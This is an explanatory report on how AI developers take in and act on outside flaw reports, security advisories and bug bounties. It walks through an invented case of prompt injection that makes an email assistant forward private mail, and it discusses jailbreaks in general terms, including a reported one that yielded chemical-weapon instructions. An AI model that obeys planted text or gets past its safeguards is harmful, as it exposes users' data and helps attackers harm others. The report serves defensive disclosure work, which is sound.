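# How AI developers use security advisories, threat intelligence and outside reports to make their systems safer

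## What counts as outside input, and the steps from report to change

Outside input is any information about a weakness or threat that reaches an AI developer from people who did not build the system. It comes from software vendors, security companies, academic researchers, users, government bodies and organisations that specialise in testing AI models. Developers need it because their own staff cannot find every critical flaw, particularly when customers use a system in settings that nobody considered during development (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, *FLARE-AI*, 2026).

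Outside information makes an AI system safer only if someone acts on it. Suppose a researcher writes to a company whose AI assistant reads and answers email (this example and its numbers are invented, here and wherever it returns below). She has found that text planted in an incoming message can make the assistant forward private mail to a stranger, an attack known as prompt injection. It worked in 6 of her 50 attempts. Someone at the company now has to find out whether she is right, how much harm the attack could cause, what to change and whether the change works. If nobody is responsible for answering these questions, the assistant stays as it was.

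### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

Security specialists and safety engineers use different terms, and reports about AI systems mix them. The broadest term is "flaw", which Longpre and colleagues apply to conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a safety or security policy, whether written or implicit. A flaw need not involve bad intent or have hurt anyone. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation.

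"Hazard" and "vulnerability" are harder to separate. Longpre and colleagues define both as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident" and note only that safety engineers use the first word and security professionals the second. A team that routes reports needs a clearer distinction. It can treat a vulnerability as a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm without an attacker. Early in their reporting form, Longpre and colleagues ask whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it, which sorts cases in much the same way.

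In the email case, the assistant's tendency to obey planted text is a flaw. It is also a vulnerability, because strangers can exploit it by sending an email. An incident occurs when this exposes a real user's message to someone who should not have it. If the assistant sometimes attached the wrong file with no attacker involved, that would be a hazard.

### Four kinds of outside input

A security advisory is a published notice that a named product or component has a vulnerability. It lists the affected versions and any remedy. Threat intelligence is analysed information about who is attacking, how they do it, and what signs defenders can look for. A flaw report describes a specific weakness in the developer's own system. A recommendation is advice on what the developer should change, often in how the company works as well as in the product.

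The ratings in this table are rules of thumb, and individual cases will break them.

| Kind | Who sends it | Reliability | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security advisory | Software vendors, open-source projects, government agencies | High on whether the bug exists; weaker on whether it affects a particular installation | Hours to months, depending on exposure and on whether attackers already use it |
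| Threat intelligence | Security companies, government agencies, other developers | Mixed; often partial, and it goes out of date | High for an attack under way, otherwise low |
| Flaw report | Independent researchers, bug bounty participants, users | Varies most, from a repeatable test to a single screenshot | Depends on severity and on whether the reporter has published |
| Recommendation | Outside evaluators, government institutes, incident investigators | Usually well argued, sometimes from limited access | Weeks or months, unless an incident or a legal deadline lies behind it |

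A published flaw is more urgent to fix because attackers can read about it. Organisations that receive flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether the reporter has gone public, or is about to, before they can set priorities.

One kind of input can also change how much another matters. The researcher's email report would become much more pressing if a security company then observed criminals sending such messages. That sort of threat intelligence can come from several sources. SC Media reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) buys material that includes malware seen in real attacks and detections from honeypots (decoy systems that defenders set up to attract attackers).

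### CVE identifiers, severity scores and the list of exploited vulnerabilities

Most advisories refer to one or more of three public systems.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a unique label for one publicly known vulnerability, so that everyone who discusses it means the same thing. CISA sponsors the CVE programme, and a research centre operated by the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs it, according to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. Authorised organisations, including software vendors, open-source projects and bug bounty providers, assign the identifiers, each within its own scope.

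The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10, based on its technical characteristics. Under version 3, a score of 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which owns the system, announced version 4.0 in 2023 (The Hacker News, *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System*, 2023). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology warns in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk", since the basic score leaves out current events and the circumstances of the organisation that runs the software.

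CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities lists those that attackers have used or tried to use. CISA adds an entry when the vulnerability has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. A failed attack counts as evidence, even one against a honeypot, but scanning and published demonstration code do not.

A vulnerability without a severity score may still be serious. NIST previously aimed to analyse every CVE in its National Vulnerability Database. Since April 2026 it has added scores and product details only to those that meet certain criteria, and MeriTalk reports that the rest are labelled "Not Scheduled". A high score alone should not decide what to fix first either. CISA (2026) now requires US federal agencies to weigh four things: whether the affected system is exposed, whether the vulnerability is on the exploited list, whether attackers can automate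 the attack, and how much control they gain. Smith (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* that agencies have three days to fix vulnerabilities with the worst combination of these factors. The directive does not bind private AI developers, though CISA recommends the approach to any organisation.

### How a model flaw differs from a software bug

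An AI system contains much ordinary software, which has bugs like those in any other program. However, the procedures that work for security advisories do not fully apply to flaws in the model itself.

Most software bugs appear every time the same code receives the same input, except for bugs that depend on timing. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce a harmful reply once and a harmless one the next time. Longpre and Appel therefore recommend in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that reporters state how often the bad output appears.

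The less often a flaw appears, the more attempts the developer needs to reproduce it. If it appears with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of not seeing it in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In the email case *p* is about 0.12. A member of staff who tries the attack ten times has about a 28 per cent chance (0.88¹⁰) of never seeing it work, and may well close a true report as "could not reproduce". It takes 24 attempts to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The tester may need more, because 6 successes in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 5 to 24 per cent, and at 5 per cent it would take 59 attempts.

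Model flaws can also affect more than one company's systems. Longpre and Appel write that if one system is susceptible to a particular kind of flaw, another often is too. A software bug can also affect many vendors through a shared component, but each vendor can check whether it uses that component. Two AI developers may share training methods and similar data without sharing any files, so nobody can look up who is affected. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. On several occasions, researchers asked the group where to report flaws that affected more than one developer, and the answer was often to file with several systems separately.

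Fixing a model is also less direct than fixing ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines of code, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and there is usually no single number to correct. The developer can instead train the model further, change its standing instructions, limit what it may do without permission, or add a classifier, a smaller automated system that inspects requests or outputs and blocks or flags harmful ones. The developer also has to know where to apply the change, since customers may reach the same model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

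Any of these measures can interfere with legitimate use. Suppose the email company adds a classifier that catches 95 per cent of messages with planted instructions and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others. If users receive 2 million emails a day and 200 of them are attacks, the classifier catches 190 attacks and flags about 10,000 innocent messages, or about 53 for each attack it catches. A classifier whose error rate looks small in a test can therefore make the product worse for many more people than it protects.

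### The steps from report to change

The same sequence serves all four kinds of input, though the work within each step varies.

1. Collect. Give every input a number, a date and an owner, whichever way it arrived, and keep the original evidence. Ask at once for missing details such as the model version.
2. Triage. Decide whether the report is valid, how urgent it is and who must handle it. At the email company, staff repeat the attack 60 times, see it succeed 7 times and pass the case to the team responsible for the assistant.
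3. Revise the risk assessment. Compare the finding with what the company believed before. Its last assessment treated this kind of leak as practically impossible. If attackers sent 200 such emails a day, a 12 per cent success rate would mean 24 leaks daily.
4. Fix. Choose a measure in proportion to the revised risk and to its cost for users. The company adds the classifier, but has the assistant ask the user before it acts on a flagged message. A false alarm then costs a click and no mail goes unanswered.
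5. Retest. Repeat the original finding and variants of it. In 1,000 attempts, 6 still succeed.
6. Record. Write down what came in, who decided what and why, what changed, how the retest went and what risk remains, in a form that someone outside the team can check. Tell the reporter the outcome.

The risk assessment comes before the fix because it determines how large the fix should be. A team that skips it may block the researcher's particular email without correcting the mistaken assumption that let it through. The team also needs to revisit the assessment after the retest. If six in 1,000 attacks still succeeded, 200 attacks a day would cause about one leak a day. This is the residual risk, which remains with the safeguards in place, and someone with the authority to accept it has to do so or ask for more work.

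Urgent cases justify taking the steps out of order. CISA advises organisations to apply a workaround when the vendor has no patch ready. The email company could likewise switch off automatic forwarding on the first day and carry out the other steps while that temporary protection is in place. It should also search its logs for earlier leaks, because the researcher may not have been the first to find the flaw. CISA requires federal agencies to make a similar check in certain cases.

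### NIST's wording on outside feedback

The best-known official text on this process is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023. It groups the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The three provisions below, quoted from NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), deal directly with outside input.

- GOVERN 5.1 calls for policies and practices to "collect, consider, prioritize, and integrate feedback from those external to the team" behind the system, on possible effects on individuals and society.
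- GOVERN 5.2 calls for mechanisms that let that team "regularly incorporate adjudicated feedback from relevant AI actors into system design and implementation". AI actors are the people and organisations with a part in the system's life, and NIST counts affected communities among them.
- MANAGE 4.1 covers the period after release. Monitoring plans should include ways of "capturing and evaluating input from users and other relevant AI actors", together with incident response, recovery and the management of changes.

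The most important word here is "adjudicated", which means that somebody has judged the feedback and decided what to do about it. Sending an automatic reply, logging the feedback in a tracking system, or thanking an evaluator and filing the document only acknowledges receipt. The decision may be a refusal, so a developer that turns down an evaluator's recommendation and gives its reasons has adjudicated it. NIST's suggested actions fit this reading. Under GOVERN 5.1, NIST proposes bug bounties and other ways of gathering feedback, and warns that consultation can become "participation washing", or consultation for show. Under GOVERN 5.2, it addresses decisions, suggesting that organisations define how much risk they will tolerate and set policies for approving, conditionally approving or rejecting a system's design and deployment.

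None of the three provisions sets a deadline, requires a retest or obliges the developer to show anyone the result, so a company with a shared inbox and a quarterly review meeting could plausibly claim to meet them all. The wording may also change. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now notes that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. None of those subjects appears in these three provisions, but NIST still listed the revision as in progress at the end of August 2026, so it is worth checking any citation by provision number against the current version.

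## Setting up channels for outside reports

A reporting channel lets people outside a company tell it about a flaw. The simplest is an email address. A vulnerability disclosure programme adds written rules on what people may test and how the company will respond, and a bug bounty also pays for valid reports. Before opening a channel, a company must decide what it will accept, who may report, what information to ask for, what legal protection to offer, whether to pay, what reporters may publish and who else to tell about the flaw.

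Many AI companies do not have even an email address for outside reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They searched security.txt files (a standard website file that says where to send security reports), the main bug bounty platforms and search engines, then checked each company's own site. In the January 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers found no channel for 36 per cent of the companies. About 40 per cent ran a bounty, 16 per cent had an unpaid disclosure programme and 8 per cent gave only a contact address.

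Only 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that build models, 48 per cent did, and only 8 per cent lacked a channel. These figures probably understate what companies accept in practice. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has fixed prompt injection flaws although its policy does not mention AI. The researchers also could not see inside private programmes, and they traced policy changes only up to August 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic opened some of the programmes described below.

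### What is in scope

Companies readily accept reports of AI flaws that break ordinary security rules. Every policy in the study that mentioned unauthorised access to data put it in scope. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of 14 mentions, but jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) were in scope in only 3 of 11, and hallucination (a model stating something false) in 1 of 7.

Piao and colleagues also collected the companies' reasons for exclusions. Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that complete prevention may be impossible. Meta says some AI flaws do not reproduce consistently, and OpenAI says they are not separate bugs it can fix directly. Google's first argument makes sense when someone gets a chatbot to swear. It is much weaker for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests, because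 the user may use the answers to harm other people.

OpenAI and Anthropic each run several programmes. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March, alongside its Security Bug Bounty, for risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. For example, it covers planted text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. Staff from both programmes sort the reports and can move them between the two.

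Anthropic limits its public bounty to infrastructure and code, but its May 2026 policy lists a separate email address for jailbreaks. It also runs a confidential bounty for jailbreaks that reveal harmful biological information (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2026). Most recently, Anthropic opened a channel for jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks.

Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Google does accept reports of some related attacks. Longpre and colleagues found that its programme covered three of Google's four categories of prompt attack and sent content violations elsewhere.

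In the table below, the entries for Google, Meta and xAI come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, as do the terms of Anthropic's cyber channel and OpenAI's confidentiality terms. The rest come mainly from the companies' own pages.

| Programme | What it covers | Jailbreaks | Access and payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Conventional vulnerabilities, such as access beyond a user's permissions | Out of scope | Public, paid |
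| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Out of scope | Public, paid |
| OpenAI biology campaigns | Harmful biological content in named products | In scope | By application while a campaign runs; paid; confidential |
| Anthropic bug bounty | Infrastructure and code | Out of scope, with an email address for them | Public, paid |
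| Anthropic biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal harmful biological information | In scope | By application; up to $35,000; confidential |
| Anthropic cyber channel | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | In scope | Open to anyone; unpaid; no confidentiality agreement |
| Google, Meta and xAI programmes | Conventional security flaws | Out of scope | Google points users to feedback tools in its products, xAI to a safety email address |

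A company can avoid many of these gaps by deciding separately which reports it will read and which it will pay for. Content problems such as toxicity and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues analysed, yet only 5 per cent of companies accepted reports of them as vulnerabilities. The researchers recommend a dedicated way to report and track these problems, even if bounties don't cover them. The email company from the earlier example could read any report about its assistant but pay only for those showing that planted text makes it send, delete or reveal mail.

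### Who may report

A reporting channel can be open to anyone or restricted to applicants the company has approved. Anthropic restricts its biology bounty partly because participants receive free access to a model with the current safeguards and a set of harmful biological questions, which the company has good reason not to give to strangers.

However, people who find a jailbreak by chance will not have applied to a restricted programme beforehand, so developers also need an open channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that outsiders have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's email address partly meets this need, but it is unclear whether people who write to it get the protections in the bounty policy, such as an acknowledgement within three business days.

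Developers also have to decide whether to accept anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymity. One was Anthropic's earlier disclosure programme, which the company has since closed in favour of its paid bounty (Anthropic, 2026).

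Anonymity protects people who fear retaliation, perhaps from an employer, but it makes it harder to check a claim, ask for missing details or agree on when to publish. Longpre and colleagues chose to make contact details optional and explain to reporters why they help. A reporting platform can further reduce these difficulties by letting staff and an anonymous reporter exchange messages. Longpre and Appel recommend this and note that a plain company email address does not support it.

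A reporting channel only helps if people can find it. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. A security.txt file is an easy remedy. Anthropic's file links to its reporting form and disclosure policy, and includes an expiry date so that readers can tell if the details are out of date.

### What information to ask for

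The forms in the survey ranged from 7 fields, in OpenAI's bounty form on the Bugcrowd platform, to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a project that collects attacks on AI systems. Each extra question can save staff time later but also gives reporters another reason to give up. The security researchers in the consultation wanted short forms, while the organisations that receive reports wanted detailed ones.

Outside reports often lack the details developers most need. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they want to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and from which country. Safeguards may differ between access methods, and local law may matter. Most reporting forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box.

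The email company's form could have five required questions:

- Which product and version did you use, and how did you reach it?
- What happened, and what did you expect to happen?
- How can we repeat it, and how often did it work?
- Has anyone come to harm?
- Have you told anyone else, or do you plan to publish?

The form could then offer optional fields for contact details, evidence files, a suggested fix and a session identifier, which helps staff find the right logs. Reporters should be able to answer "unknown". Outsiders rarely know, for example, whether a fault comes from the training data or from the model's instructions, so requiring an answer would only produce guesses.

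Some evidence should never go through the form. Possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime even when someone keeps it only to document a flaw, yet few of the 12 systems had guidance for reporters on this.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, to deal with these problems. It takes the reporter through eight steps:

- The first step asks the questions about harm and bad intent mentioned earlier, and also whether child sexual abuse material is involved. If it is, the tool blocks the normal submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.
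- The next steps collect details of the system and the flaw. The tool shows only the questions that fit the earlier answers, so a report may have as few as 6 fields or as many as 30.
- At the end the tool produces a structured file that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download it and stop there, or choose recipients from a list that the tool suggests.

The tool then sends the report to each chosen recipient, through a programming interface or an official email address, and can convert it into the format a particular organisation uses. It does not store reports by default, which avoids creating a central collection of unfixed flaws that would attract attackers.

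The evidence for the tool so far comes from design sessions in which security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found. The sessions exposed confusing terms and missing options, but could not show whether the tool brings in more reports or speeds up fixes. Longpre and colleagues leave that question to future research.

### Legal protection

Someone testing an AI system for flaws may have to reverse engineer it, collect data automatically and try to obtain harmful output, any of which the company's terms of service may forbid. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its testing rules. In their summary of *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors, Longpre and Appel urge every developer of general-purpose AI to offer one.

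In the Edinburgh study by Piao and colleagues, 67 per cent of the policies that mention AI included some form of safe harbour, compared with 18 per cent of the others. A safe harbour needs careful wording. Anthropic tells researchers to exploit a vulnerability only as far as they need to prove it exists, keep no data and leave other people's accounts alone. It generally presumes that researchers who do so are acting in good faith, but it reserves the sole right to decide, so they still bear some risk.

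A policy's scope also affects legal protection. If a policy protects research into "vulnerabilities" but excludes jailbreaks from its scope, researchers cannot be sure that it protects work on jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider this uncertainty one reason some people may not feel safe reporting at all. The company can solve the problem by adding a sentence that extends the safe harbour to any good-faith report, whether or not it qualifies for payment.

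Under rules like Anthropic's, the researcher in the email example would be fairly safe legally if she had sent her test messages between two accounts of her own, but not if she had sent them to strangers. The company's promise covers only its own legal claims. The company cannot waive criminal law or make promises on behalf of the supplier of a model that the assistant uses.

### Whether to pay

Research reviewed by Piao and colleagues indicates that bounties bring in more reports, often for less than the same work would cost inside the company. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has also warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

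There is no standard reward for reporting AI flaws. Only 33 bounties in the Edinburgh study published rewards for them. Of these, 20 paid the same as for traditional flaws of equal severity, 9 generally paid more and 4 paid less.

The rewards may cost less than the staff time. Suppose the email company's new bounty attracts 300 reports in three months and a first reading takes 45 minutes. The first readings alone would take 225 hours, or about half of one employee's working time. Rules can limit this work. Anthropic requires a working demonstration, pays only the first person to report a flaw and counts vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause as one. It may also close theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI tools without a reward.

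A company that cannot afford bounties can still run a useful channel by offering prompt replies, public credit and permission to publish, all of which researchers value.

### What reporters may publish, and when

Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a reporter tells the vendor about a vulnerability privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. The confidential AI bounties are stricter about publication. Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak they find, even after the company has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

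Developers have a sound reason for some secrecy. Anyone who reads a working method before the developer fixes the flaw can use it, and in biology the model's answers may themselves be dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they object to agreements that last indefinitely and cover far more than the dangerous details.

Such agreements, they argue, prevent governments and the public from judging how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies repair them. They also make it legally unclear whether a researcher may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness, and they drive capable people away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement in order to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. People who refuse may instead post their findings on social media, where attackers can also read them.

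The alternatives are not always better. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the safety address that xAI gives for model issues, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google's feedback tools let users label a response as unsafe but not describe the method used to get it, and users receive no acknowledgement. Google says it relies on these tools because content flaws need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Even if Google is right about how long a fix takes, it would still benefit from learning the method early.

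Both men have a stake in this. Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. The xAI episode is also one person's account of one report. But anyone can check Anthropic's restrictions on its page, and the two men's criticism of those restrictions does not depend on the xAI episode.

Developers can accept looser terms, as Anthropic does in its newer cyber channel. Reporters sign no confidentiality agreement, may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the channel after the US government had reportedly prompted a suspension of access to Fable 5. The danger of the material may also explain part of the difference, because harmful biological information stays harmful after the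 model that produced it has been fixed. That danger justifies keeping the outputs secret, but it is a poor reason to ban researchers from ever mentioning that a flaw existed.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a sensible confidentiality agreement. It would keep harmful outputs and full prompts private but let the researcher describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set period. It would also allow reports to governments and other affected developers.

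Outside evaluators can set their own terms too. The August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy* from Transluce, a non-profit, distinguishes two kinds of finding and gives developers different notice for each.

- A security vulnerability is reproducible and clearly undesirable, could soon cause concrete harm in an attacker's hands, and has a specific, feasible fix. This includes the most serious weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the problem.
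- A behavioural flaw is a problem such as deception, hate speech or excessive flattery of users. Transluce decides case by case whether to give any notice. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or only keep consumers from choosing a safer product.

By this reasoning, a developer weakens its case for advance notice when it insists that nobody can fix a content flaw soon, because waiting would achieve little. Transluce may also give no notice to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour. It can still withhold dangerous details from the public, and it may keep back some of its test prompts to check later whether a fix works.

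A developer's own policy should include a deadline as well. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities they find through its public bounty, but asks them to wait for its written confirmation and sets no deadline for sending it. The email company could promise that a reporter may publish a description of a flaw, without the working attack text, if the company has not fixed the flaw or agreed an extension within 60 days.

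### Telling other affected organisations

When a flaw affects several developers, someone has to warn each of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* leaves this to researchers, who are to send each affected organisation a separate report. Eight of the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI survey had some process for sharing reports with other organisations.

Companies that build products on someone else's model have a duty to help reports reach the supplier. If the email assistant uses a supplier's model, the weakness may be in the model, and every other customer of that supplier may have it too. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward relevant reports to the supplier or name the AI services they use and point researchers to the right policy. When the researcher submits her report, the email company should get her permission to forward it, to avoid a delay later.

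Developers can also share findings among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use the agreement more and to publish how much they use it.

For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports all year, grade them against a common standard, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and set a deadline for repairs. Afterwards it would help reporters publish, pay them from a developer-financed fund, and release figures on how long fixes take. The common standard is meant to address the complaint that developers currently judge the severity of their own flaws. Longpre and Appel describe a similar body, a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would also notify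 data providers, hosting services and app developers.

In conventional security, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has taken vulnerability reports and coordinated fixes among vendors since 1988. FLARE-AI can already send reports to the center, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part.

The main weakness of any voluntary clearinghouse is that it would need money and technical help from the companies whose failures it publicised. Companies may also worry that a written record of a flaw will help someone sue them later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this fear could lead some companies to leave reports unanswered, though they do not identify one that has done so for this reason. In the meantime, developers can remove one obstacle by stating in their terms that people who report flaws may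 warn others.

### Signs of a failing channel

A small number of reports does not show that a system has few flaws, since people may not know about the channel or may not trust it. These signs are more informative:

- Serious findings arrive by other routes. Suppose the email company learns of 20 serious flaws from outsiders in a year: 8 through the form, 7 from social media and 5 through employees' personal contacts. The form has missed 12 of the 20, and the company should ask those reporters why they did not use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that they themselves have had to rely on personal contacts to get developers' attention.
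- Reporters receive an automated message and nothing else. The company should measure the time until a person replies, because automatic acknowledgements make the figures look better than they are.
- Reports move back and forth between the security and safety teams, or sit in a queue that neither team owns.
- Staff close many reports as "out of scope" or "could not reproduce" without asking a single question. The scope may be too narrow, or the form may omit details that staff need.
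- The contact details are out of date. An expired security.txt file or a link to a closed programme suggests that nobody is maintaining the channel.
- Reporters still cannot discuss flaws that the company fixed long ago, and nobody at the company can say when they will be able to.

A company can check most of this by asking someone outside the responsible team to submit a harmless test report every few months. The tester should start from the public website, as a stranger would, and record how long it took to find the form, when a person replied and which team received the report.

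## Acting on security advisories for the software an AI system uses

Security advisories arrive by the thousand, unlike reports of flaws in a developer's own product, which arrive one at a time. Most advisories concern software the developer does not use, so to find the few that matter, it first needs to know what software its system runs on.

### What an AI system runs on

A language model is a very large file of numbers. Other software has to load the file, pass it requests, connect it to users' data and send back its answers. Outside developers write most of that software.

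| Component | What it does | A typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model-serving software, such as vLLM and Ollama | Loads a model and answers requests | A request interface that needs no login |
| Gateways, such as LiteLLM | Pass requests to one or more models | Theft of the access keys for those models |
| Machine-learning libraries, such as PyTorch | Do the calculations for training and running models | A bug in another package that the library needs |
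| Agent tools and connectors, such as Langflow and Flowise | Let a model run code or read mail and files | Planted text that makes the tool run an attacker's code |
| Cloud services | Provide computing, storage or finished models | A fault that the provider fixes without telling anyone |
| Downloaded model files | Supply a ready-made model | A file format that can run code when it loads |
| Build tools and staff laptops | Turn source code into the released product | A malicious update that steals credentials |

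Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026. More than 1,500 of them became public in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Half of the 2026 total affected frameworks for building agents. Model-serving software accounted for 212, and nearly a quarter of those came from interfaces without a login or from faults that let an outsider make the server send requests for them.

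Advisories cover some components better than others. Google's researchers note that cloud providers often fix flaws in their services without requesting a CVE identifier, so customers may never hear of the flaws. A tampered model file may also have no CVE, because it is a single bad file rather than a fault in a product.

### Building the inventory

Without a software inventory, someone has to ask every team whether it uses the product an advisory names, and attackers may exploit the flaw before all the teams have answered.

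For each component, the inventory should record:

- the exact version and its source, with a checksum (a short code that changes if the file changes) for model files
- the other packages it brings with it, since many vulnerabilities sit in software that nobody at the company chose
- every place it runs, including test machines and build servers
- whether people outside the company can connect to it
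- which passwords, keys and certificates it can read
- the person who can patch it or switch it off
- the dates when the company installed and removed each version.

The dates matter when an attacker publishes a malicious version of a genuine package. Such a version may be available for only a few hours, and a list of what is installed today will not show that a build server ran it last Tuesday.

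Tools can produce most of this list automatically each time the company builds its software. They tend to miss software that employees installed by hand, such as an agent tool someone was trying out. A company can estimate how much is missing by checking a random sample of running programs against the list. If 40 out of 50 appear, coverage is about 80 per cent, although with a sample that small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 67 to 89 per cent.

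### From an advisory to a deadline

Developers usually match advisories to their software inventory with a scanner that compares package names and versions with a vulnerability database. This has become less dependable since NIST stopped adding details to every entry in its National Vulnerability Database. NIST (2026) attributes the change to a 263 per cent rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025. It added details to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind.

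SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that NIST now prioritizes vulnerabilities that are on CISA's exploited list, in software the federal government uses, or in software that a 2021 executive order classes as critical. NIST aims to process those on CISA's list within one business day. It also moved its backlog of entries from before March 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" category.

A new agent framework that no federal agency uses could easily fall outside all three groups. Its entry may then lack the list of affected products, and a scanner that relies on it will report nothing. AI developers should also get advisories directly from the projects they depend on and from databases that record affected package versions, such as GitHub's. They can also email NIST to request details for a particular entry.

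**Developers can check whether an attacker can reach the vulnerable code.** A company may use a library without calling the faulty part of it. If the email company's assistant handles only text, a bug in a library's image decoder may not affect it.

This judgement is harder to make about AI agents. Google's researchers describe attackers who use prompt injection to exploit the parts of Langflow and Flowise that run code. If the email assistant can call a tool on an internal server, anyone who sends the assistant an email may be able to reach that tool, even if it looks unreachable. The company should treat every tool the assistant can call as reachable until a test shows otherwise.

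**Checking exposure and exploitation.** CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) requires US federal agencies to prioritise patches using the four factors described earlier. CISA publishes its assessment of three of them for every CVE. The organisation has to work out the fourth, whether the affected system is open to the internet, with the help of its inventory.

A vulnerability's absence from the exploited list is weak evidence of safety. Only a handful of AI-related vulnerabilities are confirmed to have been exploited, including one in LiteLLM and two in Langflow. The number may be low partly because few people are looking for attacks on this kind of software.

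The table below rearranges the deadlines that the security vendor InfusionPoints lists in its *CISA BOD 26-04*. Days are calendar days. "Check" means the agency must also look for signs that attackers have already broken in.

| | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not known exploited, not exposed | Next upgrade | 60 days | Next upgrade | 60 days |
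| Not known exploited, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Known exploited, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
| Known exploited, exposed | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days + check | 3 days + check |

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines "next upgrade" as the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. A vulnerability becomes more urgent when it joins the list of exploited vulnerabilities, and taking the affected system off the internet can extend the deadline for fixing it.

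AI developers can choose other deadlines, but this table is a reasonable starting point because it lets them postpone so much work. When CISA analysed one large agency, 1 per cent of its vulnerabilities needed a fix within three days and 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. One agency is a small sample, though, and Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today.

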